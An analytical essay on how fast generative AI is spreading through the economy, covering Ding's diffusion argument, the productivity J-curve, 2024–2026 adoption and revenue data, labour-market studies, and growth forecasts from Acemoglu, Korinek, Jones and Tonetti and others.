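In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the states that gained the most power from past technologies were those that spread them most widely, not always those that invented them or led the newest industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries and trained ordinary engineers to run it. Japan later took the lead in some branches of electronics, but American firms put computers to wider use.

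On this view, OpenBrain's lead of a few months over DeepCent in *AI 2027* would matter much less than how many hospitals, factories and offices in each country use AI well. dkalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary of a 2025 debate between Kapoor and Lifland, that Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Ding's book.

The adoption data fit Ding's argument about wealth. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in when they adopted new technologies. Much shorter adoption lags coincided with the rapid rise of Japan from the late nineteenth century and of the East Asian "tigers" in the late twentieth. These results cover income rather than military or political power, and they cannot show that adopting sooner caused all of the gain.

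Ding's cases also took decades, long enough for an economic advantage to turn into a military one. *AI 2027* describes a lead that a government could use directly, through cyberattacks or new weapons, before AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Ding may well be right about who will be richer in 2050, but that is a separate question from whether such a lead exists, and his work may be of little help to a president who fears an attack next year. The debate summary similarly objects that the diffusion framework may overlook competition between states and espionage at AI companies.

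### The productivity J-curve

New technologies may seem slow to pay off partly because of how productivity is measured. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls and later rises. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training and on redesigning work. Official statistics count the staff time as an input but don't count the new skills and processes as output, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later, those skills and processes raise the firm's output, but the statistics don't count them as an input, so productivity looks better than it is.

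Suppose a company pays for 100 units of staff time a year and sells goods worth 100. For three years it moves 10 of those units from production to reorganising its work. Economists can treat the finished reorganisation like a machine with an annual rental, here assumed to be 20% of what the reorganisation cost. Corrected productivity is goods plus reorganisation work, divided by staff time plus rental.

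| Year | Goods sold | Reorganisation work | Rental on earlier reorganisation | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 10 | 2 | 94 | 102 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 106 |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 6 | 115 | 108 |
| 5 | 120 | 0 | 6 | 120 | 113 |

In year 3 the company appears to have gained nothing, although its corrected productivity is up by 6%. In year 4 measured productivity rises by 15%, mostly because staff go back to making goods, while the corrected figure rises by less than 3%. Judging the technology in year 2 would therefore underestimate its benefits, while extending the trend from year 4 would greatly overestimate them.

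The J-curve can excuse almost any disappointing result, because measured productivity would be weak both if firms were investing heavily in reorganisation and if the technology were useless. Data on individual firms can help distinguish the two cases. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used census data on American manufacturers and found that adopting AI hurt productivity and profits at first, especially in older businesses. Early adopters that survived grew faster later on.

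The comparison may leave out firms that closed after AI failed for them. The data end in 2021, so they describe AI in production lines before chatbots were widely used. Still, the finding that older businesses suffered most resembles the experience of factories with overhead drive shafts during electrification.

Economists disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whether American productivity statistics already show the upturn from AI. The computer boom is an example of a clear upturn. Output per hour in American business grew by 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001, and the rise in the contribution of computing and communications equipment could account for the whole increase. That judgement rested on six years of faster growth and a breakdown of its sources. One or two good years can have other causes, such as firms running closer to full capacity, and even the estimates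 for the 1990s don't adjust for such effects.

A national J-curve would also be harder to see than the one in the table. Firms adopt at different times, so in any given year early adopters' gains and latecomers' costs partly cancel out. A flat national figure is therefore consistent with rapid progress in some firms, but it isn't evidence of it.

### What would make AI faster

AI is in some ways easier to adopt than the electric motor was. Most office workers already have the computer or phone they need, so firms don't have to scrap a working factory before they start. If old factory buildings and equipment were the main cause of delay in electrification, as David and Wright think, much of that delay doesn't apply to AI. Users can also give instructions in ordinary language, so they need less training.

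AI might even help firms redesign work. Devine reports that from 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering and installation free of charge, because factories did not gain automatically from the new system and needed expert help. This qualifies the analogy in Narayanan's AI as Normal Technology keynote, where he argued that reorganising work isn't a job for AI companies alone, just as nobody expected the electric utility to work out how factories should be laid out. AI companies can surely offer similar help now, and their products can give some of the advice.

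The utilities had most success with new factories, since few owners of existing ones wanted to write off equipment they had already paid for. The AI equivalent would be a new firm that designs its work around AI from the start. Such a firm need not wait for existing hospitals or insurers to reform, but it must win customers from them, and those customers may want a record of safe results, which takes time to build.

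Other delays, such as liability, regulation and drug trials, have little to do with plant or know-how. Institutions also slowed the spread of electricity. David and Wright explain that utilities could build large regional networks, and so sell cheaper power, partly because political changes freed them from control by town governments. *AI 2027* assumes a similar change, with special economic zones where the American and Chinese governments lift the rules that would slow AI down. Governments can do that, but whether they would depends on politics rather than on how capable the models are.

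### Where the comparison stops

David himself warned in the abstract of a 1989 paper that the analogy between the dynamo and the computer would have many limitations if taken very literally. For AI, the most important limitation is that a motor could not rearrange a factory. Engineers, managers and workers had to do that, and their time and habits set much of the pace. All the precedents depended on people in this way, so they are good evidence about AI that needs people to reorganise work around it. They give reason to expect that such AI will have its largest economic effects well after the first impressive demonstrations.

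Proponents of the pace-first account expect this to change. In the 2025 debate, Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI and checking its work. Lifland thought that role would last only briefly, until AI systems became better at checking too. He granted that Kapoor's slower course was plausible but considered rapid progress much more likely. Strong AGI could do the jobs of the engineer who redesigns the factory and the manager who retrains the staff. No earlier technology could do that, so the earlier cases can't show how fast change would be with strong AGI.

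The history of electrification still offers some guidance about strong AGI. Engineers largely knew how to lay out an electric factory by 1904, but most factories took another 15 years or more to change. Much of the delay came from the need for new buildings, new machine tools and cheap power. Strong AGI could produce the plans almost instantly, but people or machines would still have to put up the building, and a government would have to permit it.

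## How fast generative AI is being adopted

Devine could trace the electrification of American factories through one figure, the share of their power that came from electric motors. No single figure does this for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Researchers instead measure how many people have used it, how many use it regularly, what share of their working time they spend with it, and how much more they produce as a result. People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often quoting different measures. In August 2026, about 61% of American adults of working age used generative AI, but Americans spent only about 5% of their working hours with it and estimated that it saved them about 2% of their working time.

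### From 40% of adults to less than 1% of output

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and weighted the answers to match official labour statistics. They found that 39.4% used generative AI and that 28% of workers used it for their jobs. About 24% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, and about 11% every workday.

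To estimate the share of working hours spent using AI, the economists asked people on how many days they had used it in the past week and for how long on those days. The answer options were broad, so someone who reported using AI on some workdays, for 15 to 60 minutes a day, might have used it for 15 minutes on one day or for 59 minutes on each of four days. The economists added up the lowest possible values and then the highest, counting the 76% of workers who hadn't used AI that week as zero. They estimated that workers used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours, or an average of 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week.

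Bick and colleagues then multiplied this by 25%, roughly the median gain in five studies of people doing particular tasks with AI. The result is a 0.125% to 0.875% rise in labour productivity, equal to 3 to 21 minutes of extra work a week. They called the calculation extremely speculative. Firms probably put AI to its best uses first, which would make later gains smaller, but the technology could also improve.

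Narayanan and Kapoor quote these figures to show that adoption is much shallower than the headlines suggest. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Its other example is the suspicion that a chatbot supplied the tariff rates Donald Trump announced in April 2025, which could have taken a single session. The government denied this. The reply is fair about influence but weaker about national output, because a few consequential conversations don't make millions of people more productive.

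The disputed range is also out of date. The same team now publishes higher figures for 2024, including about 4.1% of working hours, which is above the top of that range.

| United States, ages 18 to 64 | August 2024, as now published | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Working hours spent using it | About 4.1% (second half of 2024) | 6.3% | 5.3% |
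| Working hours saved | 1.4% (late 2024) | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The last row uses a more direct survey question, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). It asks people who used AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In August 2026, they reported using AI for 5.3% of all working hours and saving time equal to 2.1% of all working hours. Each hour with AI therefore saved about 24 minutes, a 40% gain on the assisted work, well above the 25% from the earlier studies. With a 25% gain instead, the overall gain would be 1.3%.

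If people turned all the saved time into extra output, the 2.1% saving would have added a little under 0.6 percentage points a year to growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That is more than steam contributed to British growth at its peak, and about a third of what computing and communications equipment contributed to American growth in the late 1990s. But between August 2025 and August 2026 the savings rose by only about 0.35 points. Both savings figures also depend on people's estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, which they can get badly wrong. The open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

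### The fall in August 2026

Every measure in the table fell between May and August 2026, and the share of workers using AI for their jobs fell most, by almost five percentage points. If the survey reached about as many workers as in 2024, random sampling error would rarely produce so large a drop. Summer holidays could be a cause, but the same share rose between the spring and summer waves of 2025, according to the quarterly series in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). The survey uses an online panel instead of a random sample, so a change in who answered could also have contributed. The table's August figure of 40.5% may not be final, because Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the results, puts workplace adoption at about 44% in a comparison with personal computers dated the same month.

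Comparing August with August avoids seasonal effects. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that use among adults rose by ten percentage points in the year to August 2025. It rose by six points in the following year. Use at work rose by about four points in the first year and about three in the second. Adoption therefore still seems to be growing, but more slowly, even though models improved a great deal in the second year.

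Other surveys put the share of workers using AI anywhere from a sixth to two thirds, mostly because they ask different questions, so trends within one survey are much safer evidence than differences between surveys. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 21,648 American employees in August in which 32% used AI at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily. A European Central Bank survey the same month found that 44% of eurozone workers used it at least weekly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. In South Korea, 66.5% of workers now use it for work.

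Computer records show even lighter use than people report. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analysed 443 million working hours at 1,111 organisations. Among the people who used AI tools, 57% spent less than 1% of their hours in them. ActivTrak's customers are not a representative sample, and records of time spent in AI tools may miss AI built into other programs. Still, the result suggests that the average in the table depends heavily on a minority of frequent users.

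AI use at work is spread thinly across many occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the same economists as the American survey, asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who do them, and no task exceeded 70%. The most common use was reading documents for technical information, at 61%.

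Some of the gaps between predicted and actual use fit the idea that institutions slow AI adoption. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, though a common measure of which jobs it could help with predicts 61%. St. Louis Fed economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in such work. But 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share. Experience also seems to matter. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explain little of the difference between workers. If learning is the main obstacle, people should keep using AI for more of their tasks even if models don't improve.

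### Why firms report less use than workers

The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or about half a percentage point a month. Earlier figures are not comparable because the bureau broadened its question in late 2025.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, gives two other figures for late 2025 alongside the 18%. About 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of senior executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

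All three can be true at once. A count of firms gives a firm with 10 employees the same weight as one with 500. Suppose an economy has 90 firms of the first size and 10 of the second. If nine of each adopt AI, 18% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 78% of all workers. If about half of their staff use it, around 40% of all workers do.

Firm size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. TechInformed, describing the same note, lists other reasons, including how much use counts as adoption and what each respondent knows about the rest of the firm. Bick and colleagues found that the differences between large and small firms in their 2024 data were far too small to explain the gap, and concluded that many people were using AI at firms that hadn't officially adopted it. This fits Alexander's description of doctors who consult chatbots without asking anyone.

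But employers' attitudes matter a great deal. In the same 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employer encouraged them to use generative AI did so, compared with 7% of other workers. Some of that gap must come from employers encouraging AI where it is already useful. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States with Europe and finds that adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI, as well as to the types of workers and firms. Better models would not directly change any of these factors.

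A sudden fall in one survey has misled people before. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy". It used the Census data to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with sharp falls at firms employing more than 250 people. By the following summer the Census figure was rising again, though it was now based on the broader question, and the revenue of AI companies had grown several times over.

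AI developers publish their own usage data. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, a total that counts someone who sends one message the same as someone who works with it all day. Anthropic and Microsoft publish reports on what people ask their assistants to do. Chat records don't depend on people's memories, but each company sees only its own customers and usually doesn't know their occupations, so it has to guess which jobs the chats belong to.

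### What customers pay

Revenue is harder to inflate than survey answers, and the AI Futures Project suggests that willingness to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Axios reported in late September 2026 that it was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

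Both 2026 figures are weakly sourced. Axios relied on unnamed people, and Reuters on one unnamed person. Reports in mid-August had put OpenAI's sales at just over $40 billion, so either sales rose by about 70% in under seven weeks or the reports used different definitions. Some of the money also passes between AI businesses, as when a company selling a coding tool pays an AI developer for the model inside it.

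Even if the two figures are right, they add up to about $135 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1% of world output. That is very fast growth for two companies, but still a small part of the economy. Revenue also doesn't measure what customers get for their money. In a South Korean survey, 28% of people who use AI for work pay for a subscription themselves, at an average of 49,000 won ($36) a month, which suggests that they find it useful. The same survey has the clearest evidence that people often don't use the time they save to do extra work.

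The Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 workers in August and September 2026. Workplace users said AI saved them 9.2% of their working time, up from 3.8% a year earlier. According to The Korea Times' *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (2026), the correlation between time saved and the increase in the amount of work people did was only 0.08, and for quality it was 0.09. Time saved therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in extra work. AI could still have raised everyone's output by a similar amount, which a correlation would not detect. But if people routinely used the time they saved to do more work, those who saved the most should have increased their work the most.

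In the European Central Bank's survey, 56% of workplace users said they completed more work. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting AI's answers. Gallup also found that 21% of frequent users in America now spend more time reviewing and correcting, while 83% spend the same amount of time in meetings.

### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed these effects from coding to finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that they found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

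The gap between coding and releases is about what we would expect if coding is a third of a software engineer's job, as Narayanan estimates. A 180% increase makes coding 2.8 times as productive. If the other two thirds of the job take as long as before, the whole job takes 79% of the time it used to, and an engineer finishes about 27% more projects. The match with the 30% increase in releases is probably a little lucky, since 180% is the study's highest figure and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding.

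The flat downloads have at least two explanations. People may not want much more software than they already have, in which case faster programmers mostly compete for the same users. Or much of the new software may never be offered for public download. Narayanan speculates in his AI as Normal Technology keynote that, if agents become good enough, companies will build tools for their own teams instead of buying products made for everyone. Download counts would then leave out some of the most important changes. Counting that software would require data from inside the companies that use it, which nobody collects systematically.

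### Profits and jobs

Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are profiting from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. These are managers' own reports, and "any effect" covers effects of any size, so the effects could have grown while the share stayed the same. Spending on reorganising work, which produces the productivity J-curve, would also hold profits down at first, and competition could hold them down permanently by passing the gains on to customers.

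The most careful evidence on wages comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to administrative records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including journalists, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and 2024. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't, and used differences in employers' policies as a further check. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time.

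The study is strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years. But it ends before coding agents became common, and it covers a country whose labour laws and wage bargaining differ from America's, so it isn't conclusive evidence about what happened in America in 2026.

*No Widespread Displacement*, the August 2026 update to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's Stanford study "Canaries", uses American payroll records to compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little. In the update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Overall employment can stay stable when a gap is confined to new entrants, because firms can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone.

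However, according to the St. Louis Fed economists, even the better exposure scores explain only about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, and they do little to predict which individuals use it. The technology industry also cut back on hiring after its pandemic boom, which hurt young programmers regardless of AI. The Stanford result would be more convincing if the gap were widest at the firms that use AI most.

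The law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, and 28% reported job cuts tied to AI, up from 13% in 2025, while 32% reported reduced hiring. The question covered anticipated as well as actual use of AI, so some of these firms may have cut jobs before they had anything to replace the workers with. Narayanan says that in every case of AI-related layoffs his team examined, the company was under financial pressure and found AI a convenient explanation. He cites translation as a field where employment has stayed roughly stable even though AI was close to human quality almost a decade ago.

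### Two readings of the same figures

To Narayanan and Kapoor, these numbers look typical of the early years of a general-purpose technology. People tried AI quickly because it was cheap and ran on devices they already owned. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, they spend about a twentieth of their working time using AI, and the gain from it is smaller for software releases than for coding, and smaller still for downloads. The year to August 2026 fits their view particularly well, since the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 to around 165 while the share of workers using AI rose by three percentage points.

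*AI 2027* is consistent with nearly all of this, because it also predicts gradual diffusion before strong AGI. It focuses far more on use inside AI companies, governments and armed forces, which national averages barely capture. Agents also make hours of use a less reliable measure. Someone who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon reports five minutes of use. The top answer to the question about time saved is "more than four hours", so a worker whose agents did a whole week's work would look much like one who saved an afternoon. As agents improve, reported hours of use and time saved could both stay flat while AI does much more work.

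So low adoption today can't refute the pace-first account, but a few developments in these statistics would count against each side.

The diffusion-first account would be much weaker if finished output rose sharply soon after a better model came out, even at firms that had not reorganised. In software, this would mean that releases and sales start to rise as fast as coding activity. Among ordinary workers, use would jump at about the same time after a major release in well-managed and badly managed firms, instead of growing as people gain experience.

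The strongest evidence against the pace-first account would be use leveling off while models keep improving at their present rate. Alexander argues that bold users set the speed of adoption, which implies that use should keep rising, since each better model gives them more reason to use it. The drop in August 2026 might be the first sign of a plateau, but telling a plateau from a bad sample would take several more survey waves, with questions that also cover work done by unattended agents. Flat hours would be more convincing evidence if AI companies' revenue also stalled, because customers pay for agents' work even when the agents run unattended.

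## Growth forecasts under different speeds of progress and adoption

Surveys can measure how much people use AI today. To forecast its effect on growth, economists also have to assume how many tasks AI will be able to do and how many of those tasks firms will use it for.

### Multiplying capability by adoption

The simplest forecasts multiply these assumptions together. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem. It holds that when an activity becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains by roughly the saving times that activity's share of the economy. For AI, this gives

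productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that about 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI, that about 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, and that automating them would cut their costs by about 14.4% on average. AI would then take on about 4.6% of all tasks within ten years and raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over the whole period, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

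The first factor stands for capability and the second for adoption. The third reflects both, because the saving depends on how good the tool is and how well a firm has reorganised its work around it.

| Change to the inputs | Tasks AI can do | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice the capability | 39.8% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.32% |
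| Twice the adoption | 19.9% | 46% | 14.4% | 1.32% |
| Twice the saving | 19.9% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.32% |
| All three | 39.8% | 46% | 28.8% | 5.3% |

Doubling any one factor doubles the gain, so the formula can't show whether capability or adoption matters more. Both also have similar room to grow. The share of tasks AI can do could rise about fivefold before reaching 100%, and the share worth automating a little over fourfold. Ranking them requires estimating how far each is likely to move in ten years, which is where the two accounts differ.

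Faster progress also raises the adoption factor, because more tasks are worth automating when AI is cheaper or more reliable. The factors multiply, so the same improvement in models adds twice as much to output when firms automate 46% of suitable tasks as when they automate 23%.

Acemoglu's inputs already look low. Americans spent about 5.3% of their working hours using AI in August 2026, more than the 4.6% of tasks he assumed it would affect over a decade. They reported saving 2.1% of their working time. Labour receives about two thirds of national income, so that saving would be worth about 1.4% of output, twice the total gain he forecast for ten years. People may well overstate the time they save, and they don't turn all of it into extra work. Even so, his forecast would hold only if they overstated their savings by a factor of two and AI use stopped growing.

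Other economists get much larger numbers from similar methods. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports its result as a 1.5% gain by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. It also cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate that AI contributes 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on adoption and on how many tasks are profitable to automate. The top of that range is almost 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

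The formula counts only the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply. If AI also helps to discover drugs, materials or better AI, progress in one year increases progress in the next. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### When speed changes the kind of growth

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as tasks that differ in complexity, with AI able to do more complex ones as it improves. The results depend on how fast AI progresses and on how many very complex tasks there are. People keep some of the work indefinitely if there are always harder tasks left, but if complexity has an upper limit, AI can eventually do every task.

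| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Gradual and never complete | Rise nearly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast for many tasks, then slower | Collapse, then recover and grow again |

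In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay. New machines and buildings make those tasks more valuable, which raises pay, but they take time to build. Wages can therefore fall if automation is fast enough, even if AI never automates everything. Karger and colleagues cite productivity growth above 18% a year in Korinek's model of the economy after AGI, roughly nine times the business-as-usual rate.

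This is the clearest case in economics for the pace-first account, because the same amount of automation has opposite effects on wages at different speeds. But the speed in the table is how fast AI takes over work, which also depends on adoption. If developers built strong AGI in five years and firms took another 15 to use it everywhere, wages would probably look more like the 20-year scenario than the five-year one. Korinek and Suh attribute the speed to AI progress, but a slow rollout would produce a similar curve.

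*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, makes the pace of AI progress depend on the economy. It combines a model of AI development based on computing power, a model of how AI automates tasks, and a growth model in which people choose how much to invest. Investment buys chips, and more chips and better algorithms let AI do more tasks. Automation raises output, and people invest part of that output in more chips. Building up capital quickly costs extra, which slows this cycle.

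Readers can change the model's assumptions in an online version and see how growth responds, so it is more a tool for exploring scenarios than a single forecast. The pace of capability progress is a poor candidate for the main driver in this model, because anything that lowers the return on automation, such as a delay in adoption, also reduces the investment that pays for better AI.

### Why one very fast task isn't enough

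Both models could produce explosive growth, which economists usually take to mean around 30% a year. The main argument against explosive growth starts from the fact that most work requires several different tasks.

Suppose an insurer needs an hour of paperwork and an hour of inspecting damage for each claim, and all its staff can do both. AI then makes the paperwork 100 times faster. A claim now takes 60.6 minutes instead of 120, so the same staff can handle 1.98 times as many. A tenfold speed-up would have let them handle 1.82 times as many, so the next tenfold improvement adds only 9%. Halving the inspection time as well would raise the total to 3.9 times the original number. If only licensed inspectors could inspect the damage, and they were already fully booked, the insurer would handle no more claims than before.

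Economists describe how well one task can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, extra output of one task can't make up for a shortage of the other at all. At 1 or more, it can always do so if there is enough of it. For two tasks that each account for half of costs, output is

*Y* = (½ *Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much total output rises if the first task becomes much more productive, the second doesn't change, and workers stay where they are.

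| Elasticity of substitution | First task 100 times as productive | First task infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the slow tasks "weak links" and uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. On its figures, infinitely productive software would raise American output by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. If AI did every cognitive task infinitely well, and those tasks were a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20%. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple in the second case, so the argument depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can estimate only from past technologies.

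Computers provide some support for a low number. Jones (2026) points out in the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a phone now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a device of the early 1970s. Yet computing's share of American output has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a much larger share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper.

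The argument goes back to Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose model also allows for AI that does research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and set off a growth singularity, in which growth speeds up without limit, but the sectors that are hardest to improve hold growth down. Explosive growth remains possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

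Most of the gain therefore comes when the last tasks are automated. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, perfect automation of tasks that make up half of costs raises output by 35%. At 90% of costs, output rises to 2.7 times its original level, and at 99% to about 7 times. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds the same delay, but argues that if full automation is possible at all, removing the last bottlenecks makes explosive growth hard to avoid. It counts slow automation among the more compelling objections, but considers it unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

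The last few tasks may stay with people however good AI gets at them, either because people prefer a human or because legislators require one. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. In their model, if 5% of tasks always need people, perfectly automating the rest multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

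### The weak-link model at two speeds

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth with a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas bring more automation. They run the model at two speeds. In the first, machines improve at the rate they have across American private business, where their productivity at a given task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

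In the second run, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, but the run shows that weak links delay explosive growth without ruling it out.

The speed of progress therefore matters a great deal even in the best-known model of bottlenecks. Weak links are also different from slow diffusion. Firms in the model switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker, with no delay for training, contracts or habits, yet the remaining human tasks still hold output back. Adoption lags like those of electricity would slow growth further. However, the fast run depends on machines improving at the computer industry's pace in nursing, construction and farming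 too, which requires much more than rapid progress on AI benchmarks.

The estimates remain uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the February version, in which machines had historically improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. The March version lowered that to at least 3 points. Jones's May slides showed 13% growth in 2040 in the fast scenario, up from just under 10% in March. The historical estimates depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business could have improved as little as 0.1 points a year faster than people.

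Some critics think even the fast run is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore about how quickly AI automates tasks.

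Weak links also offer no protection against accidents or attacks. Jones's working paper with the same title as the slides argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. Economic growth requires fixing nearly all the weak links, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the financial system needs only one.

### What economists expect at each speed

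Karger and colleagues, including researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked people to forecast growth under three scenarios for AI capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate track records) and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave their own expectations, then forecast growth under each scenario and estimated how likely that scenario was.

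The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow one, it completes half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate one, it completes almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human at the task. Respondents could assume that regulation or social habits would delay its use.

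The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the later growth figures for the slow and moderate scenarios.

| Scenario | Average probability | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Working hours assisted by AI, 2030 | Working hours assisted by AI, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8% | 25% |
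| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 13% | 45% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 24% | 62% |
| Economists' own expectation | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |

Going from slow to rapid progress adds 1.3 percentage points to growth this decade and 1.5 points in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than under the economists' own expectations. But the 3.5% growth forecast under rapid progress is below the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973, and far below the growth that Korinek or Bayesian Investor describes.

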